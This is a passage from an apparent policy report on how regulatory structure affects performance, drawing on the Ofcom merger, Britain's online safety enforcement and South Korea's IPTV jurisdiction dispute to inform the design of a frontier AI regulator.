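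An agency's behaviour depends on more than its structure, and a comparison of two bank regulators suggests that its view of its own role matters as much as its list of duties. Britain's Financial Services Authority and the Bank of Israel's banking supervision department each had to keep banks sound and protect their customers. Before the 2008 crisis, politicians and the press pushed both towards customer protection, where the problems were more visible. The Israeli department saw itself as a guardian of sound banking and resisted. The British authority, which wanted to be an innovative world leader, embraced customer protection and neglected the banks' risks, which left Britain more exposed when the crisis came. A comparison of two countries can't rule out other causes of the difference.

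The usual remedy for conflicting missions is to separate them into different agencies or divisions that rarely meet, but this makes it harder to share information. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, made this argument to Congress in 2010, when critics wanted to take bank supervision away from the Fed. He said that supervising banks of all sizes helped the Fed do its other work. An AI regulator that tested models but left enforcement to someone else would have the same difficulty sharing information.

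Legislators can also leave a mission with its current agency and have a second agency monitor how the first carries it out. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency whose plans might harm a protected species must first consult the Fish and Wildlife Service. This protects a goal that the first agency might neglect, but it also puts two agencies in charge of one decision.

### Two agencies on one job

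Overlap between agencies has a bad reputation in Washington. In February 2010, Congress required its auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to look for duplicate programs and report on them every year, and GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* is a manual for that work. But Congress also creates a good deal of the overlap. The average US law gives power to almost three executive agencies, according to figures cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*.

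The classic defense of duplication is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau. He describes an airliner whose rudder developed a fault. The pilot landed using other features of the aircraft, and Landau attributes the reliability of airliners to their being "very redundant" systems. Government can work the same way. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), Freeman and Rossi imagine an offshore drilling regulator that fails to enforce its safety rules. A Coast Guard inspection of the rig might still catch the problem.

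An example with invented numbers shows how much this insurance could help. Suppose one agency catches 60 percent of the safety violations that AI developers commit, and a second, equally good agency starts looking for them independently. Each agency misses 40 percent of violations, so both miss 16 percent (40 percent of 40 percent), and together they catch 84 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

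| Invented arrangement | Calculation | Violations caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agency | 0.6 | 60% |
| Two independent agencies at 60% each; either can act | 1 − (0.4 × 0.4) | 84% |
| The same, but a quarter of violations are invisible to both | 0.75 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) | 72% |
| The same, but each relaxes to 35% | 1 − (0.65 × 0.65) | 58% |
| The same, but a fifth of violations fall outside both remits | 0.8 × 0.84 | 67% |
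| The same, but both must agree before either acts | 0.6 × 0.6 | 36% |

Independence is a strong assumption. Two AI regulators that relied on developers' own safety reports would both miss whatever the developers left out. If the reports left out a quarter of violations, an agency that caught 80 percent of the rest would catch 60 percent overall, and two such agencies would together catch only 72 percent.

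The second agency also costs money, and a single agency with both budgets might do better than 60 percent. Duplication adds false alarms too. If each agency wrongly accuses 10 percent of law-abiding developers, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will accuse 19 percent. Duplication may also raise companies' costs. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, studied partnerships between government and private contractors in China and found that more redundancy among agencies went with higher compliance costs. A company that answers to more agencies will probably have more paperwork anywhere, though building contracts in China are very different from AI safety in the United States.

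The calculation so far treats each agency's effort as fixed. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticizes earlier work for doing this. In his mathematical model, a political superior such as a legislature chooses how many agencies will handle a task, and each agency then chooses its own policy or level of effort. One agency may leave the hard work to the other, and in some cases they do worse together than one would alone. In the invented example, if each agency catches only 35 percent because it relies on the other, together they catch about 58 percent, slightly less than the single agency's 60. Each agency's rate can fall from 60 to about 37 percent before the second agency stops helping.

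Ting finds that duplication can help a legislature whose agencies have different goals from its own. It helps less if even one agency roughly shares the legislature's goals, and it may be unnecessary if the legislature can take the job away from an agency that performs badly. These results come from a model, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Jurisdictions that overlap on paper can also leave gaps. Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) pairs the problem of overlap with its opposite, in which a legislature divides up a field and assigns part of it to no agency. If a fifth of violations fall into such a gap, the two agencies in the example catch about 67 percent of all violations, with no drop in effort. If they also relax, so that each catches only 35 percent of the violations within its reach, the total falls to 46 percent. More effort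 can't close the gap, because neither agency has the power to act there. The June 2026 executive order leaves such a gap around models that are dangerous but poor at hacking.

Whether agencies can act alone matters as much as how many there are. *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (Gersen, 2014) distinguishes "Either-Or Enforcement" from "Mother-May-I" in its analysis of the 2010 banking reforms. Under the first, either agency can act alone, so adding a second one catches more violations. Under the second, each needs the other's permission, so the two agencies in the example catch only 36 percent of violations, though they also wrongly accuse just 1 percent of law-abiding developers. Requiring agreement therefore protects companies from mistaken orders but lets more dangerous products through. Licensing has the opposite effect when both agencies must approve a model before its release,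 because either can block it, so fewer dangerous models get out and more harmless ones are delayed.

### Getting agencies to work together

Freeman and Rossi distinguish four kinds of shared power. Two agencies may do the same job, as the Justice Department and the FTC do in antitrust. They may do closely related jobs, as when the FDA sets safety standards for most food and the Agriculture Department sets them for meat and poultry. Agencies with quite different missions may need to cooperate, as when border police patrol land that the Forest Service manages. Or several agencies may each be able to veto a project, such as a power line that crosses federal land.

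They prefer coordination to mergers in most of these cases, partly because Congress rarely agrees to merge agencies. The weakest tool is voluntary consultation between agencies. A statute can go further by making consultation compulsory, requiring the agency to answer the other's advice in public, making that advice the default, or forbidding action without the other's consent. Agencies can also sign agreements to divide the work or share information, or write a rule together, as the EPA and the highway safety agency did for cars. The president can also set up a council to coordinate agencies or have White House staff review their rules.

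Freeman had worked in the Obama White House on several of the policies the article describes, so she knew the tools at first hand and may have been inclined to favor them. But in food safety, a newspaper report that Freeman and Rossi cite counted more than fifteen federal agencies and 71 agreements between them in 2010, and experts still described dangerous gaps. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, adds that a statute forcing agencies to coordinate may make it less clear who answers to the president for the result.

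Congress keeps dividing power despite these costs, and Freeman and Rossi describe a model in which it does so to reach a deal. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president disagree about how strict car emission limits should be. The EPA alone would set limits too strict for some of them, and the highway safety agency alone would set limits too lenient for others. If the two agencies share the power, they will probably settle somewhere in between, and all three sides may prefer that to no law. Congressional committees also want a share for the agencies they oversee. In 2009, the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee insisted that the Agriculture Department, rather than the EPA, certify farmers' carbon offsets under a climate bill. Many committees have jurisdiction over some part of frontier AI, so a law on it could well split the work for reasons that have little to do with catching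 dangerous models.

Biber (2012), in a reply to Freeman and Rossi, treats the choice between combining decisions in one agency and splitting them among several as a permanent problem of government. The theories in this section make claims that can be tested against the history of telephone, broadcasting and internet regulation, but none implies that one agency is always better than two, or that an old agency is better than a new one.

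### Four predictions

A merged regulator should gain capacity in skills that its missions share, such as engineering and economics, and lose capacity for the mission whose results are hardest to measure. If this theory is wrong, that mission will keep its staff and attention after a merger.

A decision should take longer when more agencies must consent to it. The delay should be worst when two agencies both want to control a new service, because neither gains autonomy by giving way. Such a service should reach customers sooner in a country where one regulator can decide alone.

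An industry should find it harder to capture its regulators when power is divided, since it has to win over several agencies instead of one. Freeman and Rossi attribute this argument to others and don't claim to have proved it. Free riding could weaken the effect if each agency leaves the difficult confrontation with industry to the others.

When a law divides jurisdiction between agencies by type of service, gaps should open as the services change. Wilson's theory implies that the agencies won't reliably close these gaps themselves, even when the law gives them some room to. They will compete for the part of the new field that suits them and leave the rest. The boundary between the FCC and the FTC is one place to look for this pattern.

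## What did merging five regulators into Ofcom cost, and what did it gain?

Britain responded to convergence by merging five separate regulators of telephones, commercial broadcasting and the radio spectrum into the Office of Communications (Ofcom), which took over from them on December 29, 2003. Parliament's auditors, the National Audit Office, studied the merger in 2006 and its results in 2010, so the merger's costs are unusually well documented. They examined Ofcom again in 2023, after the government had given it responsibility for the safety of websites and apps, a subject largely new to it. Ofcom's history therefore provides evidence about both combining existing agencies to regulate frontier AI and assigning the technology to one of them.

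### Five bodies with little in common

Ministers proposed the merger in December 2000. According to the National Audit Office's *The creation of Ofcom* (2006), they expected services such as television on mobile phones to keep crossing the boundaries between the existing regulators, and they doubted that those regulators cooperated well enough. Overlapping rules already burdened some pay-television companies, and poor coordination could have delayed the switch to digital television. The European Union set the timetable by requiring Britain to put new telecoms directives into law by July 25, 2003.

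The figures below are for 2002–03, the last full year before the merger.

| Body | Work | Staff | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcasting Standards Commission | Standards and fairness in television and radio programmes | 21 | £3.9 million |
| Independent Television Commission | Licensing commercial television | 180 | £20.1 million |
| Radio Authority | Licensing commercial radio | 47 | £4.8 million |
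| Oftel | Regulating telephone companies | 234 | £18.0 million |
| Radiocommunications Agency | Managing the civilian radio spectrum | 580 | £71.5 million |
| Total | | 1,062 | £118.3 million |

The Radiocommunications Agency, an arm of the trade department, had more staff than the other four regulators combined. The five bodies had four legal forms and two pension schemes between them.

Few people opposed the merger, but it still took three years. When the main bill fell behind schedule, Parliament passed a short act in March 2002 that created Ofcom and let it appoint leaders and spend money, but gave it no power over any company. David Currie became chairman that July, and Stephen Carter became chief executive in January 2003. The Communications Act, which gave Ofcom its powers, passed in July 2003. Ministers had originally planned to open the regulator that month, but Carter had already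 moved the opening to the end of December.

The auditors considered the short act one of the best early planning decisions because it let Ofcom organize itself while Parliament was still debating its powers. Congress could likewise set up a new AI agency before settling its powers, since the agency would need time to find scarce engineers whatever those powers were.

Ofcom had no leader for the first year and a half. The heads of the five old regulators took turns chairing a steering group, and none of them was responsible for the whole project. Consultants spent most of 2002 writing a plan for Ofcom, down to individual job descriptions. The plan cost about £4.5 million, and Carter, who had his own ideas, redid much of it. The auditors recommended appointing the people in charge early in future mergers.

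### Disruption

The old regulators employed 1,152 people at the handover, and only 737 transferred to Ofcom. Carter wanted a smaller, better-paid staff that did more policy work, and he recruited from industry and consulting firms. There was no time to interview for every job, so managers below the top level matched people to posts using the old regulators' personnel records, which were often unreliable.

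Ofcom took a long time to fill some of the gaps. Its predecessors' finance teams lacked the skills to run a larger and more complicated organization, and Ofcom didn't appoint a finance director until August 2004. When it opened, 45 of its predecessors' 70 computer systems were still running.

Routine service suffered too. In 2002–03 the Radiocommunications Agency met its service standard for every licence in one category. Ofcom met it for 80 percent in its first three months and 82 percent in the following year. In a second category, the share fell from 99 to 87 percent and then partly recovered. For reports of interference with safety-of-life radio systems, it dipped only from 100 to 98 percent before returning to 100. Ofcom seems to have protected its most urgent work and let paperwork slip. A merged AI regulator would probably try to do the same, but it might find it harder to tell which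 work was urgent.

The auditors found that the merged staff had integrated fairly well culturally after two and a half years, but they relied on small focus groups and couldn't assemble one of former Independent Television Commission staff. In a 2005 survey of its employees, Ofcom compared well with other organizations in transition on setting priorities, but scored below them on involvement, empowerment and respect. One company nevertheless told the auditors that former Oftel staff seemed to perform better at Ofcom than they had at Oftel.

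### The cost of merging

The government put the cost of planning the merger at £5 million but never estimated the total cost. The trade department lent Ofcom £52.3 million, which came to £56.8 million with interest. The companies that Ofcom licensed repaid the loan through higher fees, and complained to the auditors that nobody had told them the cost in good time.

The National Audit Office then searched the accounts of Ofcom and the old regulators and found another £22.5 million, including £18.5 million for buildings that the merger had left empty. This brought the identifiable total to £79.3 million, about two-thirds of what the five bodies spent in a year. The auditors described the cost as at least £80 million, because nobody had recorded the time staff diverted from their normal work to the merger. Their 2010 report gives the same estimate as "up to £80 million", which seems inconsistent,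 since the unrecorded staff time would add to the total.

Much of this cost came from the size of the merged organizations, which left Ofcom with 45 properties. An American regulator assembled from whole agencies could face similar costs, but moving an office as small as CAISI should cost far less.

### What Ofcom saved

Ofcom's spending can look slightly higher than its predecessors' or more than a quarter lower, depending on the comparison. The National Audit Office's *The effectiveness of converged regulation* (2010) makes several such comparisons.

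| Comparison of Ofcom in 2009–10 with the five bodies in 2002–03 | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Cash spending | £3.3 million higher |
| After inflation | 14% lower |
| After inflation, leaving out new duties and adjusting for a tax that three of the old bodies didn't pay | 27% lower |
| The same, but including a £14 million payment towards inherited pensions | 19% lower |

The 27 percent figure is the best measure of how cheaply Ofcom did its predecessors' work, since it compares similar duties. But it doesn't show how much of the saving came from merging, because five separate regulators could also have cut their costs over seven years.

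Ofcom told the auditors that its five largest savings initiatives had saved £48.2 million since 2004–05, but it had counted many of the same savings again every year. For example, it cut its central operations staff from 134 to 92, saving £2.9 million a year, and kept adding that amount annually even though staff numbers later rose. The auditors compared spending in 2009–10 with spending in 2004–05 and found savings of about £23 million. Nearly three-quarters of that came from disposing of surplus buildings and renting out part of Ofcom's headquarters. A pay freeze, which did not depend on the merger, contributed £2.8 million. Reorganizing central and field staff saved only about £3 million.

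These savings averaged about 3 percent a year, close to the target the government later set for all its departments. The auditors thought a newly merged body should have done better. Ofcom also spent most of the savings on other work, so its operating costs fell by only £1.3 million between 2004–05 and 2009–10.

A rough calculation suggests that the merger could still have paid for itself. Allowing for inflation, the five old bodies' spending was equivalent to £140.9 million in 2009–10, and Ofcom spent £121.6 million. If the merger caused the whole difference of £19.3 million, annual savings of that size would recover the £79.3 million in about four years. If the merger caused half the difference, recovering the money would take about eight years.

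### What the public got for the money

In both audits, the auditors looked for benefits as well as costs, but they couldn't determine whether the merger was worth it. In 2006 they found that the government had set no measurable targets and had collected hardly any data on the old regulators' performance. By 2010 Ofcom had good internal figures, but it still hadn't said publicly how it would measure its success. The National Audit Office therefore declined to judge Ofcom's value for money, though it noted that most of the people it consulted spoke well of the regulator.

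Other countries with merged regulators had the same measurement problem. South Africa created the Independent Communications Authority in 2000, and Australia created the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) in 2005. The British auditors cited ACMA's annual report as a model because it stated two intended outcomes, the work meant to produce them, and indicators for checking that work. This is evidence that ACMA reported more clearly, but not that it had greater capacity.

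The strongest evidence for the merger comes from the 19 interviews that the auditors held in 2006 with companies, trade associations and a consumer panel. Interviewees were very positive about Ofcom's capability and joined-up approach. One said Ofcom dealt with "issues that under the old regulatory regime used to fall through the gaps". Another said engineers had dominated the Radiocommunications Agency, but neither engineers nor economists dominated Ofcom. Interviewees had mixed opinions on the cost and burden of regulation. These answers rely on people's memories of the old regulators, and a company may like a regulator for reasons that have little to do with the public interest.

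A radio company told the auditors that it used to have access to the Radio Authority's leaders, but that radio was now a small part of a much larger organization. The company's loss of access might have benefited the public if the Radio Authority had been too close to the stations it licensed, though the interview doesn't show that it was.

Customers did well in Ofcom's early years. The monthly price of a typical set of mobile services fell from £36 in 2004 to £15 in 2009. Ofcom made it much easier for rivals to sell broadband over the lines of BT, the former telephone monopoly. Oftel had opened those lines to competitors in 2000, but progress was slow. After a review in 2004, Ofcom used the threat of competition law to get BT to agree to a separate division that would serve every company equally. More than twenty providers eventually used the lines.

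Many of the people interviewed in 2006 said the old regulators couldn't have done this. They may be right about the old regulators, but the dispute was about telephone lines and didn't obviously require a regulator that also handled television. Germany had opened its telephone lines in 1996 and France in 2001, and broadband prices also fell steeply in Germany. A stronger Oftel might have achieved the same result.

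### Which missions kept their money

If merged regulators neglect the mission whose results are hardest to measure, we would expect Ofcom to have neglected broadcasting, because fairness and quality in programmes are harder to measure than phone prices and market shares. The auditors' 2010 scorecard for Ofcom had no indicator for whether programmes met standards on offensive material, fairness or privacy, although the law required Ofcom to uphold those standards.

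Ofcom's spending partly fits the prediction. Between 2004–05 and 2009–10, its yearly spending on telecoms networks and services rose from £21.3 million to £31.7 million, while its spending on broadcasting fell from £26.5 million to £23.8 million. But broadcasting may have needed less regulation, and telecoms brought expensive legal disputes.

Spectrum management is a partial exception to the theory. It took more than half of Ofcom's budget, and the auditors found its performance data relatively sparse, yet annual spending on it rose slightly, from £72.8 million to £75.3 million. The government paid for most of this work through a grant intended mainly for spectrum management, which probably protected it from competition inside Ofcom. Congress could similarly protect a model-testing office within a larger department by giving it a budget that the department couldn't spend on anything else.

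### The burden of appeals

Ofcom alone could decide some questions that would once have involved several regulators, but that didn't make it fast. In a 2010 survey of people who had taken part in its consultations, 44 percent said it didn't act on the issues in good time afterwards.

Ofcom blamed appeals. Companies can usually challenge a British economic regulator only over how it reached a decision. Under the Communications Act, they could also argue that Ofcom's decision was wrong, and a specialist tribunal could replace the decision. By 2010 companies had brought 35 appeals, which the tribunal grouped into 25 cases. Ofcom had won six, lost four and split two, while five had been dropped and eight were still open. One appeal took more than 7,000 hours of staff time in one year.

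The threat of an appeal also made Ofcom slower to reach decisions. Its third consultation on pay television closed in September 2009, but Ofcom accepted evidence until the end of February 2010 because refusing late evidence could itself have been grounds for appeal. It published its decision in March, three years after the investigation began, and companies still appealed.

These delays came from the right to appeal, not from the merger. An EU directive required a right of appeal that took account of the merits of the case, and Britain included it in the same act that gave Ofcom its powers. An American AI regulator could face similar delays even if it had no rival agencies, since frontier developers can afford plenty of lawyers.

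### A new subject for an old regulator

In 2020 the government chose Ofcom to regulate online safety. The planned law would require social media companies, search engines and pornography sites to limit illegal content and content harmful to children. Ofcom had regulated on-demand television since 2016 and took on video-sharing platforms in 2020, but the new job was much larger. The National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) cites an estimate of more than 100,000 regulated services, most of them based overseas.

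| Date | Event | Months after ministers confirmed the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2020 | Ministers confirm Ofcom as the regulator | 0 |
| March 2022 | The bill enters Parliament | 15 |
| March 2023 | Ofcom has 346 online safety staff | 27 |
| October 2023 | The Online Safety Act becomes law | 34 |
| March 2025 | Duties on illegal content take effect | 51 |
| July 2025 | Duties to check users' ages take effect | 55 |
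| October 2026 | Ofcom has issued 31 fines | 70 |
| Mid-2027 | Expected full implementation | About 78 |

Being an established agency helped Ofcom prepare. It paid for the work with radio spectrum fees that it would otherwise have passed to the Treasury, so it could hire before the law existed and before it could charge internet companies. It recruited from children's charities, law enforcement, other regulators, Google and Meta. By March 2023 it had 346 people in place, more than a third as many as its entire staff three years earlier.

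By then Ofcom had spent about £56 million on a law that Parliament hadn't passed. It forecast a total of £169 million by March 2025, about twice the identifiable cost of merging the five regulators, without adjusting for inflation. The £169 million includes several years of salaries, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that giving a new subject to an existing agency can be expensive.

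Ofcom spent two-thirds of the 51 months before the first main duties took effect waiting for the act. During that time, the government added rules on fraudulent advertising and pornography sites and dropped rules on legal but harmful material for adults. Ofcom had to keep revising its staffing estimates, which rose from almost 350 people to more than 450. It also warned that recruits might lose interest or leave if the delay continued.

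Ofcom then needed another 17 months, mainly because the duties weren't enforceable until it had written codes explaining how companies could comply. In 2023 it expected to produce more than 40 codes, guidance papers and other documents, and the auditors said the system would be fully operational in 2025 at the earliest. Woodhouse's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, now puts full operation at mid-2027. A frontier AI regulator would oversee far fewer companies, but it would also have to write standards for risks that nobody yet measures well.

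### Fines that companies don't pay

Ofcom began enforcement with websites, many of them small, that present particular dangers. In January 2025 it opened a program on age checks at pornography sites (Ofcom, *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content*, 2025). One such case ended in September 2026, when Ofcom (2026) fined a provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a demand for information. The site has since introduced the checks.

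By October 6, 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totaling more than £7 million on 11 providers, according to Griffiths's *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Only two providers had paid, for a combined £135,000, less than 2 percent of the total.

Ofcom has limited legal means of collecting the rest. It can ask a court to cut a site off from British payments or users, but only while the site is still breaking the rules, and an unpaid fine alone isn't enough. A foreign site can therefore block British visitors, ignore its fine and possibly reopen to them later. Griffiths expects larger companies to pay more readily, since they are more likely to have assets in Britain. An American regulator would have less trouble collecting from American developers but could face the same difficulty with foreign ones.

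### Does Ofcom use the powers it has?

Fines and staff numbers are poor measures of whether children are safer. Ofcom's own research found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them took effect. Witnesses discussed the finding in November 2026 at a hearing for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026).

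Several of the witnesses had helped create the law, and they put much of the blame on Ofcom. Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible when the government first proposed the system, said the act allowed more action than the regulator was prepared to take. Damian Collins, who chaired Parliament's review of the draft bill, said Ofcom had misread the law by denying that the act obliges platforms to look for illegal content themselves. These witnesses have an interest in blaming the regulator instead of the law, and Wright admitted to a sense of parental responsibility for the act. He also suggested that online dangers might be multiplying as fast as Ofcom dealt with them.

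Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped devise the act's approach, gave a more useful explanation. She noticed that Ofcom had concentrated on two things the act specifically required, systems for taking down illegal content and effective age checks. She had expected it to go further without being explicitly told to. She also thought it was too early to judge the system, because enforcement had only just begun.

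Ofcom's preference for clearly defined tasks fits James Q. Wilson's theory, and it creates a dilemma for anyone writing an AI law. Wright defended the act's broad principles by arguing that a list of rules for online platforms goes out of date almost as soon as it is finished. But if a cautious agency enforces mainly specific rules, a law based on broad principles may achieve less than legislators expect.

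Ofcom's chairman, Ian Cheshire, answered similar criticism in October at a hearing published as the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). Before his appointment, he had heard that people thought Ofcom was slow, legalistic and perhaps too big. He denied that it was too big and said it had spent a year and a half writing codes, which looks like inactivity from outside. Meta had sued it three times. That week, he said, Ofcom's head of legal was one of two people in court against 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X.

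Ofcom is still receiving new work. SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* describes a law passed in April 2026 that requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours. The law also lets ministers bring more generative AI services under the Online Safety Act, which already covers more than 130 priority offences. Ofcom says in *Making life safer online* that it must choose where to concentrate, because spreading itself too thinly would prevent lasting change. Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom would need more resources, particularly to enforce a ban on social media for children.

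## What did fights over jurisdiction do in South Korea and India?

A few years after the merger that created Ofcom, South Korea planned a similar one, but its two communications regulators fought over it. Meanwhile, telephone companies waited to sell live television over some of the world's fastest broadband lines. India created a telecom regulator in 1997 but left licensing with the telecom ministry, which also ran the main telephone business. The courts then had to decide what the new regulator could do.

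### One service, two definitions

IPTV (internet protocol television) is television that reaches the TV set over a broadband line. It can carry the same channels as cable, but customers can also use it to order films, shop or send messages.

Korean law had no category for IPTV, which offered both broadcasting and telecommunications over the same line. *The Political Economy of Convergence* (Shin and Venkatesh, 2008) explains that "broadcasting" meant sending scheduled material to the general public, while "telecommunications" meant sending and receiving information in both directions. The evening news fits the first definition, and ordering a film fits the second.

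The Korean Broadcasting Commission (KBC), which regulated television, argued that a service counted as broadcasting regardless of how it was transmitted. It agreed with cable companies that IPTV was an extension of cable television. The Ministry of Information and Communication, which regulated telephone companies, said that IPTV had grown out of telecom networks. It proposed to regulate networks itself and leave content to the KBC. Under this plan, IPTV companies would have counted as transmission businesses, which only had to register.

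A lot of money depended on the answer. The ministry's draft law would have made it easier for telephone companies to enter the market and removed the geographical limits that applied to broadcasters. Cable companies did not want to compete on those terms with KT, the largest telephone company.

Neither regulator could settle the matter alone, because each held part of the power over television. The KBC recommended which companies should get broadcasting licences, but the ministry granted them and also controlled broadcast frequencies and technical standards. Since the mid-1990s, the two had been negotiating over services that weren't clearly under either one's authority.

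The KBC resisted a merger partly to protect its jurisdiction, but it also feared that a merged regulator would bring broadcasters back under the government's control. *Broadcasting Deregulation in South Korea* (Kwak, 2010) reports that officials sat in newsrooms and censored the news under the military-backed governments that ruled until the late 1980s. The KBC took its modern form in 2000 as a break with that past, and it appointed the board of KBS, the main public broadcaster.

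### What the telephone companies could sell

During the dispute, telephone companies could sell video on demand but not live channels. Hanaro Telecom started its service in July 2006 with more than 22,000 videos from suppliers including Sony and Disney, according to *IPTV*, a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (Lee, 2007). KT and LG Dacom followed in 2007. Customers could watch programmes from the main channels only hours or days after the original broadcast, according to the trade publication OnScreen Asia.

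Even so, many people bought these services. By July 2008 Hanaro had about 850,000 customers and KT about 480,000, though LG Dacom had fewer than 10,000, according to *IPTV to Open New World* (Kim, 2008).

Campaign Asia's *Korea's turbulent TV arena* (2007) reports an estimate by the telephone company KT that each year of delay cost KT 130 billion won ($139 million) in revenue, equipment makers 350 billion won and content providers 700 billion won. The total is 1.18 trillion won, or about $1.3 billion.

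That estimate came from KT, which had an interest in ending the delay, and it was probably too high. In 2008, officials expected the whole IPTV industry to earn about 850 billion won a year by 2013, less than KT said the country was losing each year without the service. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because KT included equipment sales. But The Korea Times (2010) also reported that demand had grown more slowly since the launch than companies and officials had expected, with nearly two million subscribers across the three providers.

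Viewers probably lost less than the companies did. At the end of 2006, 94 percent of South Korean households already paid for television, mostly cable (Kwak 2007, *The Regulation of Pay Television in East Asia*). They could watch live channels but had fewer companies to choose from.

### From stalemate to licences

The government proposed a merger to end the dispute, but the regulators fought over that too. In July 2006 it set up a 20-member committee to design a single body for broadcasting and telecoms. The culture and industry ministries then joined the dispute, and Shin and Venkatesh say all four agencies claimed a share of the planned regulator. They say the plan made the dispute worse because it was bound to produce a winner and a loser.

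The KBC opposed the merger bill, which would have reduced its authority. President Roh Moo-hyun, whose government had proposed the bill, publicly called the KBC "a body with obscure legitimacy" and said it should not hold up the new regulator. Seo's *Broadcasting-Telecom Convergence Slowing* reports that the KBC's nine members held an emergency meeting and issued a statement defending their role.

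On December 28, 2007, the National Assembly passed a law that allowed live IPTV. The law divided responsibility for the service between the two existing regulators, which industry observers expected to produce more red tape. This arrangement lasted two months. After Lee Myung-bak became president in February 2008, his government abolished the ministry and merged parts of it with the KBC. The new Korea Communications Commission (KCC) opened on February 29, according to HanCinema's *New Broadcasting Body Launches* (2008).

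The KCC moved fast. Its five members approved detailed IPTV rules in late June after a three-hour meeting. It then licensed KT, Hanaro and LG Dacom in September, as Converge Digest's *Korea Awards IPTV Licenses to KT, Hanarotelecom, LG Dacom* (2008) reported. KT began commercial service in mid-November, according to HanCinema's *IPTV services take off*.

### How long was the delay?

Reports at the time put the delay at three to almost four years. They differ mostly on when it began, but none gives a starting date, so the first two starting dates below come from counting backwards.

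| Start | End | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2004, implied by OnScreen Asia | IPTV law, December 2007 | Almost four years |
| Mid-2005, implied by Korean newspaper reports | KCC's rules, June 2008 | Three years |
| January 2007, when the ministry would have allowed live service | KT's launch, November 2008 | About 22 months |

The last row is the best measure of how much delay the dispute itself could have caused. Early in 2005 the ministry, which was supposed to be the telephone companies' ally, announced that they could enter broadcasting, but not before 2007. According to Kwak, the ministry's explanation was that cable companies needed time to convert to digital and reach at least 2.23 million digital subscribers. So even if the KBC had given up its claim immediately, customers would probably not have had live IPTV before 2007.

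### Was turf really to blame?

Industry lobbying explains part of the remaining delay. *IPTV Broadcast to Start in Fall* (Cho), a newspaper report on the KCC's June meeting, attributes the whole three years to conflict among IPTV companies, television channels and production firms, and doesn't mention the regulators' rivalry. *Rent Seeking Analysis of IPTV Introduction Process in Korea* (Jung, 2009) finds that both companies and regulators were seeking rents, meaning gains from favourable rules. In Jung's account, lobbying also helped end the stalemate, because the telephone companies eventually won a law that regulated them more loosely than other broadcasters.

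Industry lobbying is hard to separate from the regulators' dispute over jurisdiction in this case. Broadcasters supported the KBC and telephone companies supported the ministry, so each regulator's claim to jurisdiction matched its industry's commercial interests. With only one regulator, the two industries would still have fought, but neither would have had its own government agency to block the other.

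The law was also unclear, but other governments resolved the same uncertainty faster. According to Lee, Hungary's media regulator decided in 2006 that IPTV was a form of broadcast distribution, like cable. Hong Kong passed a law in 2000 that licensed television services separately from the networks that carried them and let telephone companies into the market. By the end of 2006, Hong Kong had 570,000 IPTV subscribers, who made up 40 percent of its pay-television market. South Korea had none by the same measure, although it was a world leader in broadband.

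The comparison with Hong Kong only partly supports the prediction that a new service arrives sooner where one regulator can decide alone. The service arrived in Hong Kong while broadcasting and telecom still had separate authorities, which they did until 2012. Hong Kong had a statute that made clear what each licence covered. South Korea's stalemate also began to end with a statute, two months before the merged regulator existed.

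The merger probably sped up the last stage. Brown (2008), a telecoms analyst, praised the KCC's efficient progress on IPTV after years of bickering between its predecessors. But the two old regulators never had the chance to carry out the new law, so nobody can know how long they would have taken.

South Korea was also slow to pass broadcasting laws when this rivalry wasn't the main obstacle. It launched a communications satellite in 1995 but had no law for satellite television until the end of 1999, almost six years after the first draft. The IPTV law was fairly quick by comparison. Kwak attributes the satellite delay to disagreements over the broadcasting regulator's role and over whether newspapers and conglomerates could enter the market, and to governments that didn't want a media controversy before an election.

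The rivalry between regulators was therefore one of several causes of the delay, and it may have added less time than the usual figures attribute to it. The clearest damage came from announcing a merger before deciding who would lose power. The KBC could expect to lose authority under the merger, and its resistance kept the planned regulator from opening. Congress could create a similar problem if it announced a future AI agency and left existing offices to compete for places in it.

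### What happened to the merged regulator

South Korea had more trouble merging its telecom and broadcasting laws than merging the agencies. Kim's *Law to Quicken Convergence of Broadcasting, Telecom* (2008) reports that in August 2008 the Korea Communications Commission (KCC) planned to send the National Assembly a bill to combine the laws. Sixteen years later, South Korea still regulated IPTV separately from cable and satellite television, according to the industry association AVIA's *South Korea 2024 Pay TV Matrix* (2024).

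The merger changed some policies. The old ministry had refused to let new companies offer phone calls over WiBro, a little-used wireless broadband network, because it worried about the profits of the three big mobile operators. Within five months, the KCC was considering the idea. The new regulator seemed less protective of the operators than the ministry had been, but Brown attributes the change to pressure from President Lee's government to lower phone bills. He also doubted that the plan would work.

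This political exposure was a more serious problem in broadcasting. The president chose two of the KCC's five members, including the chairman, and the parties in the National Assembly chose the other three, so the president's side normally had a majority. Critics had warned before the merger that a body under the government would let the president control who ran the public broadcasters. Civic groups kept pressing for the KCC's independence after it opened, according to Kim (2018), *Establishment of the Korea Communications Commission*.

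Even technical rules could affect party politics. The IPTV rules of June 2008 also let larger conglomerates own television news channels, raising the asset limit for owners from 3 trillion to 10 trillion won. Lee's party wanted to go further and let newspapers and conglomerates own part of the main broadcasters. Conservative newspapers, which mostly supported the party, welcomed the proposal. The broadcasters, which Kwak says had sided with the previous governments, opposed it.

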